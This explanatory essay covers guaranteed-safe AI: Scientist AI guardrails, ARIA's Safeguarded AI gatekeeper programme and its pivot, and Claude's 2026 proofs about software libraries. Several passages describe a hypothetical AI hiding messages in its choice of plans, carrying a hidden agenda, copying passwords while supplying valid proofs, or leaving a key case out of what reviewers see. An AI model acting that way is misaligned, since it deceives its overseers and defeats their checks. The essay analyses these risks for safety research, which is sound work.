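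The co-author's reply describes a design that works even if nobody detects the error. Suppose a relief valve can always bring the pressure down from 98 or below. If the valve takes over whenever the pressure reaches 98, the tank never bursts, whether the chance of the pressure rising is 51% or 90%. The proof is about the valve rather than the AI, so people need to look only a step or two ahead. This is a good arrangement wherever a system can recover, but it offers little protection against an AI that has already released a virus.

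Shorter deployments also reduce the risk from errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved to meet the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. The same formula is behind Yudkowsky's billion rewrites, but here it applies to errors in the model. However, people would have to re-verify the system after each short run, and ε is itself an estimate.

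Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems a little unfair, since a guarantee can depend on stated assumptions and a monitor can check whether they hold. But he is right that people who need the monitor have something weaker than the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests.

The remaining reply is to begin with AIs too weak to deceive anyone effectively. Anthropic ranks AI systems by "AI Safety Levels", and in 2024 the fourth level, ASL-4, meant roughly human-level ability. Dalrymple and colleagues thought systems below that level could do most of the proving. They described an AI that learns only from mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. In Szegedy's plan, one model translates theorems from ordinary language into a formal one and another tries to prove them. If a proof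 passes and the formal theorem is useful in the same places as the original, the system treats the translation as correct and trains on it. The proof alone isn't enough because a mistranslated theorem can also be true.

Such an AI would know very little about people or the physical world. That makes it safer as a prover but useless for writing a world model, which requires that knowledge. The reply therefore works for proofs, where a checker already protects people, but does much less for world models, where people need protection. AI also did not develop this way. Claude, which wrote the software proofs of 2026, is a general-purpose model.

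A more capable AI might also hide messages in its answers, for instance through its choice among acceptable plans. Choosing from a thousand such plans could convey about ten bits. The co-author proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems, however, have only one good solution. People could ask for the alphabetically first acceptable plan, but the AI would then have to prove that every earlier plan fails.

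### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to the problem of an untrustworthy AI author. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they proposed building Scientist AI, which would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

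When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI can act as a guardrail:

1. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, which people may write in ordinary language.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

In the tank example, if it rated 50% and 51% as equally plausible chances of going up, it would average the two risks and report about 4.9%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would then block the tank from starting. This approach doesn't prove that the risk is below any figure, but it also doesn't require a formal specification, which Bengio and colleagues thought was probably impossible to write for the difference between right and wrong.

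Scientist AI would write the whole world model and interpret the rule, so the objection to AI-written models applies in full. The answer lies in its training. Language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies, whereas Scientist AI would learn to explain why someone wrote a sentence, with the sentence's truth as one possible cause. It would keep no memory between questions, and its training would not reward it for its answers' effects on the world. People could also ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it would gain nothing from a self-fulfilling prediction.

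A theory could still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expected the preference for short theories to work against this, because each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less likely. An agenda would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. They thought the threat needed more research. I agree, because a factor of 1,024 is reassuring only if the system has also found a theory without an agenda that explains the data equally well.

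The estimates may be wrong. They approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, but no finite amount ensures that the system has found every good theory. Bengio and colleagues compared the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system off with every theory that human scientists have proposed, and make the guardrail stricter when its estimates are uncertain. If the estimated probability of harm is 0.5% but the true probability could plausibly be 1.2%, a guardrail with a threshold of 1% should block the action. This margin protects better against errors in judging known theories than against a danger that no known theory covers. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so its builders have to keep up with the leading AI companies.

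In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build Scientist AI, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025). The following summer, a team he led published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give many dishonest answers in a coordinated way. The training does not encourage this and penalises the inaccuracy involved.

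This is close to what MIRI once wanted, an argument about an AI's own aims that people construct before they build the AI, but it is narrower. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger systems that use the predictor to act. The argument also depends on assumptions about training, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them.

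## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, a month before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, ARIA launched Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple's direction, giving him £59 million of public money over four years to test his ideas, as The Next Web (2024) reported. By the end, he wanted to show at least one AI system that outperformed existing methods at a narrow but valuable task, coped better when things went wrong, and came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. One candidate task was balancing an electricity grid. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement could save a great deal.

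In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a companion paper, Dalrymple used the board game Go to explain why he wanted proof as well as testing. The best Go programs play far better than any human, but a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to beat programs that experts rated above DeepMind's AlphaGo. The programs failed to detect when he was about to capture a doughnut-shaped group of their stones, a weakness that their playing strength had not revealed. Dalrymple allowed that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, but he thought people could use such an AI to produce narrower systems and verify those instead.

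### From requirements to a running controller

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, called his central idea a "gatekeeper". This is the checked system through which a powerful AI's outputs must pass before they take effect. A call for proposals from April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), adds some detail. The workflow goes roughly like this:

1. The people whom a system will affect discuss which risks they would accept, and AI assistants help them turn the result into a formal specification.
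2. Experts and AI assistants build a world model of the relevant part of the world from scientific papers, data and the experts' own knowledge.
3. People review every change to the specification and the model, as programmers review one another's code.
4. A much more powerful AI, confined to a secure computer system, trains a controller for the task. If verification turns up a situation in which the controller fails, the AI trains it further on that situation.
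5. The powerful AI searches for a certificate that the controller keeps the risk below the agreed limit.
6. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
7. People decide whether to deploy the controller.
8. While it runs, a monitor compares events with the world model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if a safety check fails.

Much of this comes from the open agency architecture, but Dalrymple now planned to model one industry at a time instead of most of the planet. The assistants in the first two steps would be limited to roughly human ability, while the AI that trains controllers and finds certificates might be strongly superhuman. This is a neat answer to Bensinger's dilemma about weak and strong helpers, because the stronger AI does work that a proof checker can check and leaves the work that only people can check to the weaker ones. The plan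 still depends on the confinement holding, and a human-level assistant could still mislead a tired reviewer.

The guarantee has to hold in every condition that the specification covers, not just on average. Suppose a controller for refrigerated deliveries spoils 0.1% of loads in ordinary weather and 5% in heatwaves, and one delivery in a hundred takes place in a heatwave. In random tests, about 0.15% of loads will spoil. If the limit is 1%, the controller will pass those tests but fail Dalrymple's requirement, because it exceeds the limit in heatwaves. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple relaxed the standard of proof slightly and also accepted risk estimates that become correct only as computing power grows.

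### A specification for harm

The thesis includes a sample specification, which in a simplified form is

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

Suppose an AI manages 1,000 deliveries, each carrying one patient's medicine, and 20 of them would spoil if it did nothing. By rerouting trucks, it saves 17 but spoils one load that would have arrived safely, so the number of spoiled loads falls from 20 to 4. The checker still rejects it because it harmed one patient in 1,000 who would otherwise have been fine, which is ten times the limit.

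Many hospitals would accept that trade, so whoever writes the specification must decide whether to allow it. The calculation also requires the world model to predict what would have happened to each load if the AI had done nothing. Records of real deliveries can show how many loads spoiled, but not which of those would have survived a different decision.

### How the backup controller works

In one design that Dalrymple cited, a verifier checks each proposed action before the AI takes it, to confirm that a backup could still reach safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes control at once, while it can still help.

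Suppose a truck's refrigeration has broken down and its insulated boxes will stay cold for ten more hours. The AI proposes a five-hour drive to a town that is three hours from the nearest cold store. The total is eight hours, so the verifier allows it. On arrival, the boxes have five hours left. The AI now proposes a four-hour drive to a place two hours from a cold store. That would take six hours, so the verifier rejects it, and the backup heads for the cold store three hours away, arriving with two hours to spare.

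If a cold store is within reach at the start, and the verifier allows only drives that keep one within reach, then one is always within reach, however bad the AI's proposals are. The relief valve proof in the previous section used the same step-by-step argument and had the same kind of weakness. Here, a border queue of more than two hours on the last stretch would spoil the medicine unless the world model included such queues.

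### Three technical areas and a larger hope

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at a claim that sceptics make:

| Technical area | The sceptics' claim | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A language, software and proof checker that experts can use without being mathematicians |
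| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification could not compete with ordinary AI | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation |
| Applications | The economy would adopt ordinary AI anyway | A real organisation using a certified controller |

For the scaffolding, he wanted a language in which people could connect models from different fields. A lockdown in an epidemic model, for instance, should change electricity demand in a grid model. He wanted his researchers to design rules for building lists of the kinds of things that exist, rather than write one fixed list. Experts and AI assistants would then describe each field.

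The programme planned to make the scaffolding open source but do the machine learning in secret, because a method for making an AI provably follow any specification would work equally well for somebody with a harmful one. The thesis therefore called for strict security and a diverse board to decide what to release.

Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments and AI companies saw their choices. He used a simplified game in which each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. In the revised thesis, he estimated that people currently expected this safer route to take 30 years of research and bring 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI. On those terms, nobody would want to cooperate. He thought a successful programme could shift expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would make cooperation rational for each player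 who expected the others to cooperate. He put the real figures, after a successful programme, at 10 years and 20%. These numbers are his own judgements, but they show how much depended on how long the safer route would take.

### Keeping medicines cold

HASH, a software startup, was one of the teams that ARIA funded to explore applications, with a project on pharmaceutical supply chains called SAILS. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes several possible uses, including one for medicines that must stay between 2 and 8°C on their way to patients. At present, staff typically learn from a sensor that a shipment has already become too warm, then assess whether the product is still usable. HASH proposed an AI that would predict the problem and prevent it, perhaps by rerouting the shipment or pausing it somewhere cool.

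In Dalrymple's workflow, the world model would contain the expected temperature at each stage of the journey, the alternative routes, the rate at which each product degrades, and the supply of replacements. The safety specification would include these rules:

- never recommend an action that makes overheating or freezing more likely;
- never let anyone deliver a product that has failed or still needs an assessment;
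- always correctly detect when a shipment leaves its temperature range;
- never divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.

Some of these rules are harder to prove than others. The ban on delivering unassessed products is largely a rule about software, which must refuse to release a batch until somebody has approved it. Correct detection depends on thermometers, and a proof about the software can't help if a sensor in the middle of a pallet reads 6 degrees while a box at the edge is at 10. Taken literally, the rule against riskier actions would stop the AI from choosing a faster route for an urgently needed drug if that route raised the risk of spoilage from 1% to 1.1%.

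HASH's work in 2025 covered only the early steps. Its staff conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. They built a library of supply-chain processes, turned these into mathematical models with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers, and generated realistic artificial data to test ideas on. They did not report a trained controller or a safety certificate. HASH planned to run pilots with multinational firms in 2026, and put automated action last in a six-step path to deployment. Before that, companies would have to combine their data, write down how they make decisions, and get used to AI that monitors, predicts and recommends. Many interviewees did not want full automation soon and wanted to be able to check and change an AI's decisions before these took effect.

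The team found it hard to gather the facts needed for a world model. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a June interview, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons said that a supply chain may look like ten steps but really have 50, with 20 branches. Company data was often messy or left out the decisions that mattered, and much of the missing knowledge was in experts' heads. Chief technology officer Ciaran Morinan added that two people might use the word "model" or "specification" for some time before discovering they meant completely different things.

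Dalrymple had asked for applications in fields that scientists already understood in principle, where the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts. Supply chains seem to fit well. If experts still have to spend months explaining how a supply chain works, a faster theorem prover will not save them much time, and a less well understood field would presumably be harder.

An Oxford team also worked on the electricity grid. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the project ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and focused on AI that coordinates millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators had not adopted such AI because it lacked safety guarantees. One aim was to prepare the project's software for the gatekeeper workflow. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two key outputs: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits,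 and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid by quickly changing how much power their chips use. Neither output proves that a controller is safe, though both could be valuable to a grid operator.

### The cancelled £18 million grant

The machine learning area covered the AI that was supposed to train and verify controllers. ARIA planned to fund it in two phases. In the first, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In the second, one organisation would receive £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget.

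ARIA's call for the large grant, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. The winner had to be a non-profit based in the UK, with world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million from other funders. AI companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. Applicants had up to ten pages for technical plans and up to forty for questions about the organisation, such as who would sit on its board, how it would protect its work, and how it would stop investors or a later restructuring from diverting it from its mission.

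ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Close to the deadline, he had mentioned to two colleagues that they would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

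He explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund would arrive "soon by default", because AI companies would develop them anyway, and that a dedicated team would therefore add much less than he had supposed when he designed the programme. ARIA had partly anticipated this. Its calls had asked applicants to predict how much of the improvement in their results would come from their own work and how much from general progress in AI.

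Dalrymple's forecast was right about finding proofs, as OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow shows. General-purpose AI models can probably also do much of the drafting for world models, if an organisation like HASH gathers the facts. But the grant was also meant to create a secure institution that would confine a powerful AI and release only what people had verified. Better models do not create such an institution, and after the cancellation the programme had nobody to build it.

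### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, in which teams would have built products for power grids, supply chains and similar systems. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. Future applications would focus on cybersecurity.

ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of supplying AI, in which customers would get a controller with a guarantee instead of open access to a general-purpose chatbot. This would make the world much safer only if the most dangerous AI was not also on general sale. Otherwise, a criminal could use someone else's AI to attack a hospital even if the hospital's own controller was certified. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA wrote that fast progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can be used for both good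 and harmful purposes.)

Dalrymple then stepped down as director and became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it as technical specialist since before the launch, took over. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had earlier led the US military's HACMS programme on verified software.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into the first technical area, now called tooling. She wrote that she was changing direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. She decided to focus on making society more resilient instead.

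By ARIA's own account, the programme had been wrong about the pace of AI, the availability of dangerous models and the prospects for agreement, but ARIA did not report that gatekeepers can't work. Nobody in the programme had trained a controller in a secure facility or put a certified controller in charge of part of a power grid, so the sceptics' claims about machine learning and applications remain untested.

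The three mistakes are probably connected. Faster progress made the technical plan easier, since AI could find proofs sooner, but it also left less time to carry the plan out. In Dalrymple's game, players had to accept restrictions for ten years or more. A government that expects dangerous AI within three years, or thinks its rivals already have it, has little reason to agree to such long restrictions.

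### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Ammann's thesis starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents can write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants to build open-source tools that let large numbers of agents produce software, models and other work that comes with formal proofs.

Existing proof tools suit people who edit text files one at a time. In the system Ammann describes, agents would share a database of programs, specifications and proofs. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its results later, so thousands could try different approaches at once. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so agents could rely on the theorems in it, provided the checker and the axioms were sound. It would also keep failed attempts and any counterexamples to help later agents avoid the same mistakes.

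For example, one agent might prove that the part of a server that reads incoming messages never reads past the end of a message. Another could use that theorem to prove that a malformed message cannot crash the server. If a third agent then rewrote the message reader to make it faster, the database could reject the new version until some agent proved the theorem for it. Without this check, the second agent's proof would stop applying to the running server without warning.

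People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects these to become the main places where mistakes can survive, because machines will check nearly everything else. Her team therefore wants software that shows reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions and lets them trace why an agent made a particular choice. HASH is designing one such interface. Other researchers are studying how people who disagree about acceptable risks should settle on a specification, and how a regulator can tell that a proof applies to the product under review.

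The new thesis retains much of the 2024 mathematics, including certificates, run-time monitors and backup controllers. It also retains the aim of a modelling language that can handle uncertainty even where people cannot agree on the probabilities. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed as active a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates, the kind used for the pressure tank in the previous section. It listed Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed, which may mean only that the work had reached its planned end.

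### Proofs about an AI and proofs by an AI

In both theses an AI finds the proofs, but the proofs serve different purposes. In 2024 the aim was to prove that an AI's outputs were safe. The main output was a trained controller, another AI that would go on to make decisions about trucks or power stations. Only outputs proven safe were supposed to leave the secure facility, so the proofs would also have limited what the powerful AI inside could do to the world.

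The work on cybersecurity mostly uses AI to prove that other software is correct. For example, agents might write a login server and prove that it never admits anyone without a valid key. The finished server contains no AI. The proof helps protect the server's users against attackers, including those who use AI, but it does not cover the agents that wrote the server, so an agent could supply a valid proof and still copy the owner's passwords.

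| | Certified controller | Verified login server |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | An AI that acts in the world | Ordinary software |
| What the world model must describe | Roads, weather, equipment and patients | The programming language, the network and the attacker's abilities |
| Main danger it reduces | Harm from the controller's own decisions | Break-ins by people or AIs |
| What restrains the AI that finds the proof | A secure facility | Whatever precautions its operators take |

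The two purposes overlap, since the server's code is also an AI's output and the proof shows that it meets its specification. They differ when an AI can affect the world in ways other than through proven code. Dalrymple's original plan was meant to close off those other ways. Ammann's tools could still help someone do this, but most companies that run AI agents today give them direct access to computers and the internet.

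ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from 20 May, takes the optimistic view that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI." Ammann is more cautious. She thinks AI agents can help a great deal without anyone trusting them blindly, but that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether people should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

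I think both statements are right, because they apply to different parts of the work. A checker protects against invalid proofs. But the agents will also help draft specifications, look for unusual cases and decide what is worth a reviewer's attention, and no checker can verify that they do this honestly. Suppose an agent shows a reviewer 40 unusual cases for the login server but omits the one in which a cancelled key still works. Every listed case is accurate and the proof about the server is valid, but a former employee can still log in. A team of five overseeing thousands of agents will have to rely on such lists much more than a team that wrote the server itself.

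Dalrymple designed his 2022 plan to work even if alignment research did not succeed in time, but the new programme depends on that research continuing to work for at least a few more years.

### The cybersecurity call

ARIA set aside £20 million for the May 2026 call. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important pieces of security software and prove things about them with AI. A separate "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

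- for six weeks, each blue team builds and verifies a component while the red team watches and prepares;
- for one week, the red team tries to break it;
- for one week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

The red team looks for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover, which is a better use of human and AI testers than rechecking what is already proved. But a week is short, particularly for a red team that has to attack several systems at once, when a hostile government could spend a year on one of them.

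One of ARIA's suggested targets involves WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections between computers. Companies run extra software on top of it to control which devices may connect to which others. A blue team would prove that a device can discover and reach only the devices that company policy allows. It would show that this rule holds at the start and that every permitted change, such as adding a laptop, replacing a key or cancelling someone's access, preserves it. The reasoning is the same as for the heater and the truck, but the world model is much smaller.

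The team would still assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the service that confirms people's identities makes no mistakes. If that service accepted an attacker's false identity, the attacker could get in and the theorem would still be true.

ARIA restricted the call to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. This excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, which runs to trillions of pounds a year worldwide. Even if the work succeeded completely, most of that cost would remain, but defenders could give more attention to the remaining problems.

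ARIA also suggests that teams verify the proof checker itself, since all the other guarantees depend on it. So far people have mostly used checkers to catch honest mistakes. Agents that try millions of proofs and count every accepted one as a success may eventually hit a bug that lets a false theorem through, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone.

ARIA had planned to choose the first teams by the end of July 2026 and have them start work on 1 September, but it kept the call open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October as the next cut-off for proposals, and in November ARIA's *Funding* page still had an invitation for blue teams to apply. As of 3 December, ARIA had not made public who the successful applicants were or what they were verifying, but its *Safeguarded AI* page said they would be announced "in the coming months". Their projects must finish by the end of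 November 2027, a month before the programme is due to end.

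## Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, 2026

In October 2026, while ARIA was still taking applications from blue teams, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read images or unpack compressed files. The proposals since 2022 had all assumed that AI would soon do formal work that was impractical for people to do themselves. This study is a good test of that assumption because it can be compared with a well-documented human effort.

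### What a proof about software cost people

That effort is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. A mistake in a kernel can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that their kernel's C code always does what an abstract description of the kernel specifies. The proof covers about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to the research group Trustworthy Systems.

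Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went on the kernel itself and 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a program of a million lines would take nearly 1,500 person-years to verify. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take only 6, but even at that rate few companies would pay for verification.

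Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One of the simpler ones is that the kernel's code is always in every program's memory map. Any new feature had to preserve all of the more than 150 invariants. One late addition changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify.

Students' projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then uncovered 144 more. Many of these were typing errors or misreadings of the design, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The team still had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and well over a thousand lines of start-up and assembly code were correct.

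DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether this kind of work helps against real attackers. In its HACMS programme, engineers rebuilt much of the software of Little Bird, an uncrewed Boeing helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components. Hackers working for the programme could easily have taken over the original. In 2015, given six weeks and access to one part of the new system, they could not reach the flight controls. An attack tests the assumptions behind a proof as well as the proof itself, though one team's failure doesn't prove that nobody could succeed.

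### What AI could prove in 2025

A year before the study, AI performed far below this level on most tests. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 did best, solving 38% of 4,006 programming problems in Lean. A Gemini model came second with 12.7%, and Claude Opus solved 6.1%.

Models did better in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in many of the small steps. GPT-5 solved 76.4% of one set of problems in Dafny, but only 30.7% in Verus, a tool for Rust programs that also uses a solver. When the task also came with a description in ordinary language, GPT-5's scores fell to 68.8% in Dafny and 22.4% in Verus.

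Progress was clearest on DafnyBench, an easier test in which a model gets a program and its specification and must restore the missing hints that the verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in the 2025 benchmark. It also warns that this is local repair and doesn't fully test whether a model can build proofs about a large body of real code.

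### Turning tests into theorems

The 2026 study involved real code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the work was motivated by AI's ability to easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software, which means the usual defences are no longer enough.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. For each test, somebody has written a short piece of code called a harness, which passes the input to the library. A harness for a library that reads XML, a common document format, might do this:

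```
receive a string of bytes
ask the library to read it as an XML document
exit
```

*Pre-QED* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes how the study turned such a test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The file contains all the code the program needs.
2. The compiler also inserts checks, called sanitizers, that make the program crash if it uses memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined. Without them, such errors might silently corrupt data.
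3. The pipeline states a specification for this program.
4. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and Rocq's small core accepts or rejects it.

The specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can test only a tiny fraction of them.

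People had written the harnesses earlier, for testing. The requirement not to crash is the same for every program, so Claude did not have to decide what "secure" means for each library, and nobody had to write 239 separate specifications. The world model consists of formal descriptions of the processor and the Linux operating system. To rely on one of the theorems, a person must understand the harness, the requirement and those descriptions, and trust Rocq, but can ignore the proof.

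Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems estimates that the seL4 proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high. At the same rate, Claude's proofs would make a stack about 450 metres high.

| | seL4, 2009 | 123 libraries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One kernel, designed with proof in mind | Existing libraries, compiled |
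| What the proof shows | The kernel does exactly what its specification describes | The program exits normally on any input under 64 MB |
| Who found the proof | People, over about 20 person-years | Claude |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Main things taken on trust | The compiler, hardware and some low-level code | The models of the processor and Linux |

Claude's proofs would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. This comparison overstates the achievement, because a good human prover tries to keep a proof short, whereas Claude used roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Proving that a program never crashes is also much easier than proving that it always does the right thing. Even so, no organisation would have paid people to write such proofs for 123 libraries.

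The libraries were also harder to verify in one way, because their programmers had generally written them with no thought of proof. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had both argued that engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove things about, and the seL4 team did this, for example by running the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off. However, the result can't be compared directly with the percentages from 2025, because 123 is the number of successes rather than a success rate, and OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects.

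### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Nobody can prove that a program never crashes if it sometimes does, so trying to prove the theorem for a faulty library could lead Claude to the fault. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

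Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because large inputs are slow to test. Suppose a program reserves 128 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total in a 32-bit number. This works for inputs of up to 33,554,431 bytes. With one more byte, the total reaches 2³², the stored number wraps round to zero, and the program reserves no memory. A fuzzer that tries billions of short inputs will never trigger this bug, but a proof that covers inputs of up to 64 megabytes has to account for it.

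The bugs are perhaps the most convincing part of the study, because a library's maintainers can confirm a bug by running the input that triggers it, without knowing Rocq.

### What the theorems leave out

The proofs apply to the machine code that the compiler produced, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct, which was one of the assumptions behind seL4. Claude had to deal with any mistakes the compiler introduced, as well as any in the supporting code included in the file. A proof of this kind would cover a flaw like the one a programmer found in the Lean runtime beneath a verified version of zlib.

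But people do not normally use these programs. Most laptops and servers have x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and software companies usually leave out the sanitizers because they slow a program down. A user's copy of the library is compiled separately, and the compiler could introduce an error that the verified copy doesn't have. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof that AI models, guided by human experts, produced for a complete x86 program under Linux. This closes part of the gap, though x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

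The sanitizer for memory errors puts forbidden zones around each block of memory, so it can miss an access that jumps over a zone and lands in another block in use. A program could make such an access without crashing, and the theorem would still be true.

According to OpenNET, the formal model also leaves out programs that do several things at once, libraries that a program loads as it runs, and hardware faults, which Rowhammer attacks exploit. These gaps matter less here than they would in a proof about a drone or a virus.

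The harness is a more practical limitation. The XML harness above gives the library one complete document and then exits. A real program might supply a document in two pieces, or use the same reader again after an error, and the proof covers neither case. *Pre-QED* tries to fix this for 29 libraries with "verification harnesses", which model every legal way of using a library. Somebody then has to decide which uses are legal. If a harness wrongly excludes something that real programs do, the theorem won't cover it.

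Claude might also need to redo a proof whenever a library changes, and popular libraries change often. Redoing a proof for seL4 could take a person-year. If Claude can do this work without expert help, the only cost would be computing, which would make verification practical for software that people are still developing.

### Beyond "it doesn't crash"

A program that unpacks compressed files could avoid crashing by returning an empty file every time. A specification must describe the correct output to rule this out. The study included some work of this kind, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard that defines the compression format. People wrote that standard in 1996, and much of it is already close to mathematics. For example, the first two bytes of a zlib file, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31.

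Python was a harder case because in practice its rules are whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. The study produced an interpreter for part of the language and a proof that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour. No theorem could show whether that account matched CPython, so the researchers had to go back to testing. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the formal account and CPython, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The disagreements, about 850 in total, were all in known unusual cases.

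The risk is greater when AI writes the description of the program as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny had an AI model describe some of the company's software in formal languages, mainly Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but if the AI had left a faulty step out of its description, it could have proved the description correct while the software stayed broken. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing models and specifications. Their employer sells formal verification, but the Python example supports their conclusion.

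The library proofs largely avoid this danger, since Rocq works on the machine code itself and Claude cannot misdescribe it. They strongly support Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that AI would soon write proofs about software quickly and at scale, and their claim that people can use such proofs without trusting the author. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

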